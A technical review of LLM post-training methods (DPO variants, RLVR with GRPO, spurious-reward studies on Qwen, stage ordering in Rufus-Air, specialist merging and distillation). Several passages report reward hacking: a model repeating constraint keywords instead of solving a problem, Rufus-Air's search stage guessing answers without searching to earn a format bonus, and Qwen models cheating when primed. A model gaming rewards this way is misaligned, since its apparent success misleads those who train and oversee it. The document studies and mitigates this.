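| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO ranked worst of these methods at the three smaller sizes but best at 7B, while SFT ranked first at 1.5B and 3B but last at 7B. Taken at face value, these results mean a ranking of objectives can reverse within a single model family, so small experiments could be a poor guide to a larger run.

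Three details weaken that conclusion. The first is that the scores in the table count an answer only if it is in the expected format, which is why the 3B model appears so weak. Before training, it scored 62.9 under a looser rule for finding the answer. At 7B, the looser rule lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raises SFT's by 3.9, which leaves them at about 80.9 and 80.3. Nearly all of SimPO's lead over SFT therefore came from writing answers in the right format.

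Another problem is that Li ran SimPO with a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5. The chosen response clears the margin only if its average log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by γ/β. With the same γ and a β of 2, that is 0.25. With Li's settings it is 5, so the chosen response's tokens must typically be about 150 times as likely as the rejected one's. The poor results at small sizes may therefore reflect a β carried over from DPO more than a weakness of SimPO.

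The 7B runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. LoRA made little difference at 3B, so it probably does not explain the reversal. But Li also found a bug that had made runs with different seeds process the data in the same order. After fixing it, Li repeated the comparisons only at 1.5B and 3B, so the 7B ranking has not been rechecked.

Li's other main experiment compared 20 objectives, including DPO, at 1.5B with five runs each. After correction for multiple comparisons, none was significantly better than ordinary DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. ORPO came closest to a significant improvement, scoring 53.9 against DPO's 49.8. With only five runs each, ORPO's lead could still be real, but the result gives a team little reason to switch.

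The choice of method also mattered much less outside the training task. SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and a form of reinforcement learning differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K at 1.5B but by only 0.5 on MATH. These results all come from one model family, and every run started from an Instruct model that Alibaba had already post-trained. The study therefore shows that rankings may change with size, but not whether they carry over between families or hold for a true base model.

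### Two base models under domain shift

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did start from true base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B. They trained each model on one kind of material and tested it on another. In the hardest case, the preference data covered summaries of informal Reddit posts, and the test included news articles. An LLM judge compared each summary with a human-written one.

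The table shows Llama's win rates when all the training data came from Reddit. GRPO is a variant of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

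The three methods scored within two points of each other on news, so these results give a team that cares only about the new domain little reason to prefer any of them. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the gaps that DPO specialises too much in its training domain and that GRPO prevents this. But DPO's gap is large because it did so well on Reddit, and its news score still rose 22 points over SFT.

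Changing the data had a larger effect than changing the objective. SFT alone on news summaries written by a stronger teacher model raised Llama's win rate on news to 83.4%. Also using those summaries as the chosen responses in DPO gave 78.5%. A tenth of the teacher's data worked about as well as all of it. However, the resulting summaries were less varied, with many following one template that began "The article discusses", and the judge did not penalise this.

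The two base models sometimes responded very differently to the same training. After SFT on news and DPO on Reddit, Llama won 67.8% of comparisons on Reddit and 56.8% on news. Olmo won 91.0% and 60.4%, so the gap between its Reddit and news win rates was almost three times as large as Llama's.

The results for Olmo and Llama differed most clearly on safety. Karouzos and colleagues trained both models on a teacher's responses to prompts about violence, then measured how often the models' own responses were safe. Olmo scored 95.6% on these prompts after SFT alone, and adding DPO lowered its score to 63.1%. With the same teacher's data, Olmo scored above 95% under both KTO and ORPO. Llama scored above 95% under all three objectives, so testing only Llama would not have revealed the problem with DPO.

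## Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and its dependence on the base

Lambert and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the last stage of Tülu 3, for tasks whose answers a program can check. Its effects depend strongly on the base model, and some base models improve even when the rewards are random.

### The objective

For a prompt x and the model's answer y, training maximises the average of

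v(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here v is 10 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The second term is the KL penalty from the derivation of DPO, and its reference model is the checkpoint from which RLVR started. Lambert and colleagues chose the reward of 10 after pilot runs and did not tune it further. The effect of β depends on its size relative to the reward, so the β of 0.05 in their final 8B run is equivalent to 0.005 with a reward of 1.

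They trained with PPO, but many later studies use GRPO. In GRPO, the advantage of answer i, which sets the direction and strength of its update, depends on the rewards of the model's other answers to the same prompt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the model's four answers are 102, 96, 112 and 107. Only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, which gives advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Training makes every token of the first answer more likely and the tokens of the others less likely.

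With two correct answers out of four, the advantages would be +1 and −1. A rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A base model that never solves a problem therefore can't learn from it.

GRPO can make several updates from one batch of answers, and it limits how far they can go. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The objective for that token, leaving out the KL penalty, is

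min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function keeps ρ within the given range. With ε at 0.2, a rewarded token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%, and a penalised token stops contributing once its probability has fallen by 20%.

### What RLVR added to Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues used 29,946 prompts. Half came from the training sets of GSM8K (7,473) and MATH (7,500). The other 14,973 each combined an instruction from the Tülu 2 data with constraints of the types used in IFEval. For these prompts, the program checked only whether the response met the constraints. The table shows scores before and after RLVR.

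| Test | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 |
| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 |
| Safety | 87.2 → 85.5 | 89.0 → 88.3 |
| Average of twelve tests | 64.4 → 64.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 |

The clearest gain is on GSM8K at 8B. The IFEval gain at that size is seven of the 541 prompts. The team also picked the final 8B checkpoint by its MATH and IFEval scores, which biases both scores upward. The 0.4 rise in the 8B average could be noise.

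The 70B model barely moved from its starting point, probably because of its low learning rate. In early runs with a higher rate, the KL divergence rose sharply and the average score fell. The model also had little room to improve on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5. The 405B version gained 7.4 points on MATH, so size alone does not explain the 70B model's small gains.

Training harder for the target benchmarks raised scores on them, and some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, but these runs did worse on other benchmarks. In most experiments, the average score fell as the model moved further from its starting point, which is a sign of over-optimisation. Constraints are easy to over-optimise, as with the model that ignored a mathematics problem and kept repeating its keywords.

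Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the checked reward, but this made the results noisier and lowered the GSM8K score. In another experiment, they started from an SFT checkpoint instead of the DPO model trained from it. The SFT checkpoint, the weaker of the two, reached the same reward on the training problems but moved further from its starting point to do so. Stronger starting models usually did better on the test questions.

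Base models may also differ in how readily they exploit a faulty check. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward programs, cites work in which Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task properly) even after researchers had primed it to cheat, whereas Qwen models of similar size did not.

### Random rewards that work on Qwen

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answers in RLVR with progressively worse signals. They trained ten models with GRPO and tested them on MATH-500, which contains 500 problems from MATH. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model pretrained on extra mathematics, which scored 49.4% before this training.

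| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | +13.8 |

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when only wrong answers earned rewards, but models from other families mostly did not. OLMo 2 7B started at 9.0% and improved significantly only with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started at 36.8%, and spurious rewards generally left its score flat or lowered it. Models from the same family tended to behave alike, which Shao and colleagues attribute to similar pretraining data.

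They then tested two published methods that had produced large gains on Qwen. One trains on a single problem, and the other rewards the model for agreeing with its own majority answer on the test questions. Both worked on Qwen models but usually brought no gain on other model families. Either method would have looked like a general advance to a team that tested only on Qwen.

### Habits from pretraining

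Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model was already doing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves a problem by writing Python code and predicting its output, although it cannot run the code. The table shows how common this was before training and how accurate the answers were. The last column gives the score when the researchers forced every answer to begin "Let's solve this using Python."

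| Model | Score | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | Score with forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 65% | 60.9 | 28.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 54% | 52.6 | 17.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 92% | 39.9 | 61.5 | 22.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | 21.4 | 98% | 21.0 | 40.0 | 18.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.0 | 0% | – | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8 | 0% | – | 36.8 | 15.2 |

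Using code was associated with better answers only in the two Qwen2.5-Math models. After training with any of the spurious rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in about 90% or more of its answers. On average across the rewards, 58% of its improvement came from problems where it switched from plain language to code.

Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by rewarding only answers that did not contain the word "python". The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as they had predicted. Rewarding wrong answers still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before, so code cannot be the whole explanation. OLMo 2 7B SFT, whose code was mostly bad, had got worse with either reward before this restriction. With the restriction, it gained 8.9 points from the format reward and 5.5 from rewarding wrong answers.

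The forced opening raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points without any training, compared with 21.4 points from training with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, and argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a better prompt. Graphcore Research's summary, *Spurious Rewards*, compares the paper's starting score of 49.4% with another measurement of 64.3%. From the higher score, random rewards would have added about 6.5 points, correct ones about 14, and the format reward nothing. This comparison may be too harsh, because a better prompt might also have raised the trained models' scores.

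### How a coin toss can favour a habit

Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping. Without it, the effects should cancel out on average, because random rewards favour no answer over any other. Once a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, clipping blocks further rewards for it but not penalties, so the average push is downwards. Below the lower limit, clipping blocks penalties but not rewards, which pushes the probability back up.

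This treats common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, which it can easily pass. A token with a probability of 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which it can never pass because probabilities can't exceed 1, so it is never pushed back down. Over many updates, the model does more of what it already does often, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B means writing code.

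When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved scores, but results varied widely between runs, and some still reached high scores. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found more evidence that the algorithm was responsible for the effect of random rewards. Scores stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, which follow the theoretical update more closely, but changed under PPO and GRPO.

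*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the paper found the bias from clipping too small to carry a useful signal and saw gains on models outside the Qwen family. It suggests instead that random rewards harm a stronger model less because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Shao and colleagues still gave clipping as the explanation when they revised their paper in February 2026.

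### The contamination dispute

A simpler explanation is that Qwen's training data contained the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and counting how often they completed the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
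| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It failed on the two newest sets, as would be expected if it had memorised the older problems. The results in *Spurious Rewards* fit this pattern. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, weak and spurious rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards worked clearly better.

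Wu and colleagues then generated five- and ten-step arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Because the exact answers often have long decimals, the researchers gave partial credit for close answers. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and ended above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave only marginal, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these faded on the ten-step ones. Inverted rewards made performance collapse.

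They conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. Their audit is strong evidence that Qwen had seen these problems, but the training experiment is weaker evidence that this caused the gains. Novelty is not the only difference between long decimal arithmetic and competition mathematics, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

Memorisation and clipping could also work together. Wu and colleagues argue that a memorised answer consists of high-probability tokens, which clipping favours. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports signs inside the models that training with spurious rewards switches Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B, but not Llama or OLMo, from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

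Lambert, who co-wrote *Spurious Rewards*, suggests an explanation between the two in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. Qwen may have trained on MATH problems with the numbers changed, together with solutions written in code. It would then have learned both a useful habit and problems close to those on the test. Outsiders can't check this because Alibaba has not released the training data.

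### Random rewards on OLMo checkpoints

OLMo 2's pretraining is open, and Ai2 has released checkpoints from throughout it. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used these checkpoints to test both explanations. They ran reinforcement learning on newly generated GSM8K-style problems, starting from successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. Some of these checkpoints came from mid-training, the last part of pretraining, when developers switch to a smaller mixture of selected, task-focused data.

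| Checkpoint | Score before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of main pretraining | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | – | +26.8 |

Four of the eight random-reward runs from the second checkpoint ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Leaked test questions can't explain this, because the problems were new. But across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean change with random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. This variation may be why the finished OLMo 2 showed no benefit in the earlier study, although that study also used a different test.

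Mao and colleagues also trained both checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more whichever checkpoint had written the answers. On the earlier checkpoint's answers, it gained 4.5 points on average, against 0.6 for the earlier one. On its own answers, it gained 13.7, against 2.9. The two should have improved equally if random rewards work because strong models write better answers, as the earlier paper claims.

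They also replaced the questions in the training prompts with random tokens. A mid-training checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in its best run when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Without that instruction, no score rose above 23%. The model could not have learned any mathematics from these prompts, so training must have made it better at using abilities it already had, perhaps just by making the way it answered more consistent.

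These results rule out test leakage as a complete explanation, because the problems were new. But the models may well have seen problems of the same type during mid-training, which would be a milder form of leakage. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

The published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on several model families and including a run with spurious rewards as a control. If random rewards produce nearly the same gain as the real reward, the gain is not evidence that the reward or its data would help another base model. Tülu 3's modest gains are more credible than many larger ones on Qwen, because Tülu 3's base model comes from a family that mostly did not respond to spurious rewards.

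### Preparing a base model for reinforcement learning

Correct rewards also work better on some base models than on others. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, with no SFT beforehand. Accuracy rose substantially in most cases, but strict format rules held back base models that were poor at following instructions. The problems also had to be easy enough for the model to solve sometimes, as the formula for GRPO's advantage implies.

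In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied why some base models improve more than others under reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B in the same way on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, and Qwen improved far more. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its work, abandon failing approaches, set intermediate goals and reason backwards from the target, whereas Llama rarely did.

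When Llama was first fine-tuned on examples of these habits, its improvement from reinforcement learning matched or exceeded Qwen's. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, so the habits mattered more than whether the solutions were correct. An SFT stage can therefore supply habits that a base model lacks, which is encouraging for anyone moving a recipe to a new base. However, the main comparison covers only two small models and one game.

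*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changed the base model itself by continuing the pretraining of Llama models for 200 billion tokens, then for another 20 billion in each of three versions with different kinds of worked reasoning. After reinforcement learning, these models largely closed the gap with Qwen2.5. One high-quality mathematical corpus improved the later results, but another did not. The method requires a lot of compute, since even the first 200 billion tokens exceed Mellum2's larger SFT run.

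A base model's benchmark score is a poor guide to whether it needs such preparation. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on the synthetic arithmetic. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other 55%. A short trial of reinforcement learning would have revealed this difference.

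## Stage order, and rival recipes on the same base model

Recipes are easiest to compare when they start from the same base model, because the difference in scores then cannot come from the base. GLM-4.5-Air-Base and Llama 3.1 each have at least three published post-trained versions, including the developer's own.

### Three recipes on GLM-4.5-Air-Base

GLM-4.5-Air-Base is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters for each token. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on it and says in the *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* that it shares the complete training recipe. Rufus-Air, built on the same base, followed in September 2026. Chang and colleagues ran their own tests of INTELLECT-3, Rufus-Air, the base model developer's own GLM-4.5-Air, and Nemotron-3-Super, an Nvidia model of similar size with a different base.

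| Test | Content | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Rufus-Air | Nemotron-3-Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Unfamiliar constraints | 33.6 | 29.3 | 76.9 | 68.6 |
| Multi-challenge | Instructions over several turns | 36.0 | 36.5 | 65.8 | 50.7 |
| Tau2-Telecom | Customer service with tools | 32.7 | 40.8 | 93.0 | 72.4 |
| BrowseComp | Difficult web searches | 22.7 | 12.3 | 37.1 | 35.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 50.6 | 46.0 | 65.6 | 59.2 |
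| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 59.6 | 70.1 | 76.4 | 71.6 |
| AIME 25 | Competition mathematics | 84.2 | 83.8 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| GPQA | Expert-written science questions | 73.9 | 72.4 | 75.6 | 75.9 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | Creative writing | 60.3 | 45.4 | 53.0 | 61.5 |

The three recipes on the shared base differ by 60 points on Tau2-Telecom and 48 on IFBench, but by less than 5 on AIME 25 and GPQA. Rufus-Air is also within a point of Nemotron-3-Super on both AIME 25 and GPQA. Chang and colleagues explain that their recipe changes the model most in the areas it trains most, and only one of its reinforcement learning stages targets mathematics and science. Models at this level also have little room to improve on AIME.

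Chang and colleagues' comparison of their own model, Rufus-Air, with its rivals needs some care. The other two recipes on this base date from 2025, so Rufus-Air could draw on newer public data. The team also ran most of the agent tests in the software it had used to train Rufus-Air, and the rivals had not been trained in that software. It tuned the reasoning stage against GPQA and kept the coding checkpoint that scored highest on LiveCodeBench, so neither benchmark is an unseen test in Tülu 3's sense.

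Test settings can affect scores as much as the model does. In the Tau2 tests, another language model plays the customer. When Chang and colleagues changed the customer from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5, GLM-4.5-Air's score on the retail version rose from 57.0 to 80.7. The score of an earlier Rufus-Air checkpoint rose less, so its lead over GLM-4.5-Air shrank from 12 points to 6. On the telecom version, the models ranked in the same order with all three simulated customers.

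The lead on AIME 25 could be noise, because the test has only 30 problems and repeated runs of one checkpoint differed by 4.6 points, about as much as the three recipes do. Those repeated runs, however, used fewer attempts per problem than the scores in the table. The 43-point lead over GLM-4.5-Air on IFBench, which is scored by a program, is too large to be noise.

### Rufus-Air's eight stages

Each stage of Rufus-Air continues training from the previous stage's checkpoint. Every stage after SFT uses reinforcement learning, but with a different source of reward.

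| Stage | Source of the reward | Scores before and after | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | – | 512 |
| Reasoning | Answer matching and puzzle checkers | GPQA 68.2 → 73.5 | 64 |
| Coding | Tests run on the program | LiveCodeBench 68.6 → 75.9 | 256 |
| Instruction following | Programs and an LLM judge | IFBench 63.8 → 77.8, Multi-challenge 31.1 → 55.8 | 64 |
| General agent | Final state of a simulated service | Tau2-Retail 74.0 → 83.8 | 128 |
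| Coding agent | Tests run on the finished work | SWE-bench Verified 65.6 → 67.8 | 128 |
| Search agent | LLM judge with the correct answer | BrowseComp 34.2 → 37.2 | 128 |
| RLHF | Learned reward model | Arena-Hard v2 creative writing 38.6 → 53.0 | 72 |

The LiveCodeBench scores here come from a different test set-up than those in the comparison above.

Rufus-Air gained much of its lead over GLM-4.5-Air before the stage that targeted the skill being tested. On BrowseComp, it was already 11.5 points ahead before the search stage, which added 3 more. On SWE-bench Verified, it had its whole 15-point lead before the coding agent stage. Much of this early lead probably came from SFT, because the SFT data contain many agent sessions, but Chang and colleagues do not report these tests for the SFT checkpoint.

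The IFBench score's history is clearer. After SFT, the model led GLM-4.5-Air by 24 points. Its score rose another 6 points during the reasoning and coding stages and 14 during the instruction-following stage, then fell by about a point before training ended.

Some other gains shrank or disappeared. The SWE-bench score ended at 65.6, the same as before the coding agent stage. Seal-0, a test of searching through conflicting web pages, rose from 48.6 to 54.0 in the search stage but finished at 51.4. The AIME 25 score was 90.8 after SFT, higher than in the finished model.

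The GPQA score seemed to fall from 73.5 to 67.9 during the coding stage, then recovered. Two measurements of the next checkpoint differed by 2.3 points (71.1 and 73.4), so part of that fall may be noise. Chang and colleagues did not run the same tests after every stage, so readers cannot trace most of the later gains and losses to a particular stage.

### Putting rewards that are hard to game first

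Chang and colleagues put rewards that are prone to reward hacking late in the sequence, so that the model trains for less time after being exposed to them. They also order the stages from basic skills to advanced ones.

The reward in the search stage originally included a small bonus for putting a final answer in the required format, and the model learned to game it by guessing without searching. The team removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward. A model can still make two pointless searches and then answer from memory, so the team checks the transcripts for this.

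Instruction following is an exception to the rule, because its LLM judge is easier to game than the programs that check the two agent stages after it. Chang and colleagues justify placing it early by saying that the model could already do most of what this stage asks, so there was little room to fool the judge. They saw no serious gaming, but since the rule allows such exceptions, it does not determine the order by itself.

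Tülu 3 ran preference tuning before RLVR, whereas Rufus-Air leaves its preference-based stage until last and does not use DPO. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that GLM-5, a later model from the developer of GLM-4.5-Air, goes from reasoning to agent tasks to general training. This is close to Rufus-Air's order, but the similarity does not show that the order is best.

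Malik and colleagues found that reward models often failed in PPO when their lineage differed from the policy's. Rufus-Air's RLHF stage used a reward model derived from Qwen3 8B, which is from a different family than the policy, yet training with it raised both Arena-Hard scores. A shared lineage is therefore not essential, although a reward model built from Rufus-Air's own checkpoint might have worked better.

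Chang and colleagues tested some of their choices with ablations, in which they changed one thing and compared the results, and based others on experience.

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Reasoning before instruction following | Earlier experiments, then a comparison on this base |
| The rest of the stage order | Experience and the compute budget |
| Filtering prompts by difficulty | Experience, and how the training algorithm works |
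| A simpler advantage formula in the search stage | Two runs that differed only in the formula |
| Prompts for RLHF | Trial runs with several prompt sources |
| Rewarding only required features of a response | A trial with optional features, which made responses long and repetitive |

The search-stage ablation tests removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. This division discards the size of the differences between rewards. If 15 of 16 answers get zero reward, the remaining one gets the same advantage whether the judge gives it full marks or a tenth of a mark. With an inconsistent judge, small grading errors therefore become large updates. Without the division, the model scored higher on held-out questions at every matching training step, ranging from 55.8 to 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 with it.

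Chang and colleagues say only that the order as a whole worked. The seven stages after SFT can be arranged in 5,040 ways, so nobody could test them all, but even one full run in a different order would have been informative.

### Choosing prompts of the right difficulty

GRPO and similar algorithms need a mix of right and wrong answers to each prompt. Chang and colleagues therefore prepared the reasoning stage by removing prompts that the current model solved more than 80% of the time or never solved. They also removed prompts that GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, could not solve, because the question or the reference answer might be wrong.

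During training, they sampled four times as many prompts as they needed and kept those with an average reward above 0 and no higher than 0.8. As the model improved, problems that had been too hard entered this range without anyone having to reorganise the data.

The filter for the search stage was much stricter:

1. Start with 36,614 questions.
2. Remove those that the model can answer with its tools switched off, about a quarter of the total.
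3. Try each remaining question eight times with tools. The model never succeeded on 15.5% of them and always succeeded on 31.4%.
4. Keep the questions with one to three correct answers, about 2,200.

The coding stage kept problems that the model had failed in all four trial attempts. This makes sense because four attempts are too few to show that the model can't solve a problem. If its true success rate on a problem is 5%, it will fail all four attempts 81% of the time. During training, the model made 64 attempts per problem, which at the same success rate gives a 96% chance of at least one success.

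These filters depend on the model being trained, so a team with a different base model should repeat the filtering instead of copying the final list of prompts. A stronger base model would already solve many of the 2,200 search questions, and a weaker one might solve none.

### Three recipes on Llama 3.1

Meta's Instruct models, Ai2's Tülu 3 and Nous Research's Hermes 3 all start from Llama 3.1. Lambert and Timbers describe Meta's recipe as six rounds of the same steps. In each round, Meta trained a reward model, generated several responses to each prompt, kept the best for SFT and then ran DPO. The best models from one round generated the responses for the next. Tülu 3 instead goes through its three stages once.

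Lambert and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of all three for the Tülu 3 paper.

| Test | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu 3 | Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.3 | 83.1 | 80.4 |
| BigBench-Hard | 73.8 | 82.0 | 82.1 |
| MATH | 56.4 | 63.0 | 41.9 |
| IFEval | 88.0 | 83.2 | 76.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.4 | 49.8 | 28.4 |
| Safety | 76.5 | 88.3 | 57.9 |
| Average of twelve tests | 73.4 | 76.0 | 68.3 |

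Tülu 3's lead over Meta's model comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval and safety. Without those two tests, Tülu 3 averages 77.4 and Meta's model 77.1. Tülu 3 still leads Hermes 3 by 4 points on the other ten tests, and about half of that lead comes from MATH. Nous Research designed Hermes 3 to follow its system prompt closely and refuse few requests, so its low safety score is partly deliberate.

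As with Rufus-Air, these results come from a team testing its rivals' models itself. On the unseen tests at 8B, Meta's model did better than Tülu 3.

The recipes differ by 21 points in mathematics here, but hardly at all on GLM-4.5-Air-Base. The comparison is loose because the tests differ, but it shows that the base model alone doesn't determine the mathematics score. Recipes may differ less in mathematics now that most include long reasoning data and reinforcement learning.

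### Snowball's branching lineage

Some newer recipes don't follow a single sequence of stages. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the open research project Marin. The team post-trained more than 100 versions of it and recorded how they were related.

The released version has 14 models in its lineage, with 15 connections between them, whereas a simple chain would have 13. Each connection is SFT, RLVR, model merging or final-token preference optimisation (a form of preference tuning). Each generation was better overall than the one before, but most checkpoints got worse on at least one of the project's tests.

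A recipe of this kind is hard to transfer because the team chose many of the steps after seeing what the previous checkpoint did badly, and another base model would have different weaknesses. Repeating the 14 steps exactly would also not reproduce the judgement the team used to reject other versions.

Feuer rates Snowball as about equal to OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which puts it nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Across the project's tests, Snowball's mean rank was 8.13 and GPT-OSS's was 8.93. Mean ranks had to differ by 4.14 to be statistically significant, so the results are consistent with a tie but also with a sizable difference in either direction. The code, data and design decisions are public. Feuer promised a full technical report for November 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

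### Training specialists and combining them

Training a model on several skills at once can improve some and weaken others. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), about a model for use inside a company, reports that reinforcement learning on several domains together consistently harmed instruction following. The model's other rewards rose, but it followed strict constraints less reliably. The team instead trained three specialist models from one SFT checkpoint and merged their weights.

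The simplest form of merging averages each weight across the specialists. This adds no computation at run time, because the result is a single model of the original size. In *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the average of two agent specialists scored higher than both on two tests, between them on a third, and slightly below the stronger one on a fourth. The paper treats merging as a way to balance abilities, not as a reliable improvement.

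According to *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026), merging can also fail badly when specialists are each trained on a single objective, because their weights can move too far apart to combine well. Its remedy is to train each specialist on a mixture of all the domains, weighted towards its own domain.

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation avoids averaging weights. Lambert and Timbers describe it as follows:

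1. Train a specialist for each domain, with SFT and then reinforcement learning.
2. Have a general student model write its own responses to prompts from all the domains.
3. At each token, compare the student's probabilities with those of the specialist for that domain, and train the student to reduce the difference.

The difference is the reverse KL divergence:

D = Σ P_student(v) · log( P_student(v) / P_teacher(v) )

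The sum runs over every possible next token v. Suppose there are only two, and the student gives them 60% and 40% where the teacher gives 90% and 10%. Then D = 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31. The penalty comes from the second token, which the student uses far more often than the teacher does. This method gives the student feedback on every token it writes, whereas RLVR usually gives one reward for a whole answer.

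Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2 introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation in January 2026 with about six teachers, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra later used more than ten each. Lambert and Timbers say the method spread because mixed reinforcement learning had become expensive and made skills compete, because separate groups in a company can train specialists in parallel, and because researchers had learned how to make on-policy distillation work. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 do not use the method, and neither does Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which trains specialists but combines them by SFT on their responses.

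Nobody has compared these methods with a single sequence on the same base model and data. Chang and colleagues did not try specialists for Rufus-Air, whose later stages mostly left instruction following intact.

Averaging specialists and distilling them both make a recipe depend on its base model. *Occamy-1.0* could average its specialists because they had the same architecture, tokenizer and lineage. Distillation is more flexible, but comparing probabilities token by token is only straightforward if the teacher and student share a vocabulary. A team that switches to another model family will usually have to train all the specialists again.

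### What it costs to repeat a recipe

Rufus-Air's SFT stage ran on 512 H200 GPUs for about 13 days, or roughly 160,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $480,000. For the later stages, Chang and colleagues used a checkpoint from just past the halfway point of SFT, so a team that stopped there would need about 85,000 GPU-hours.

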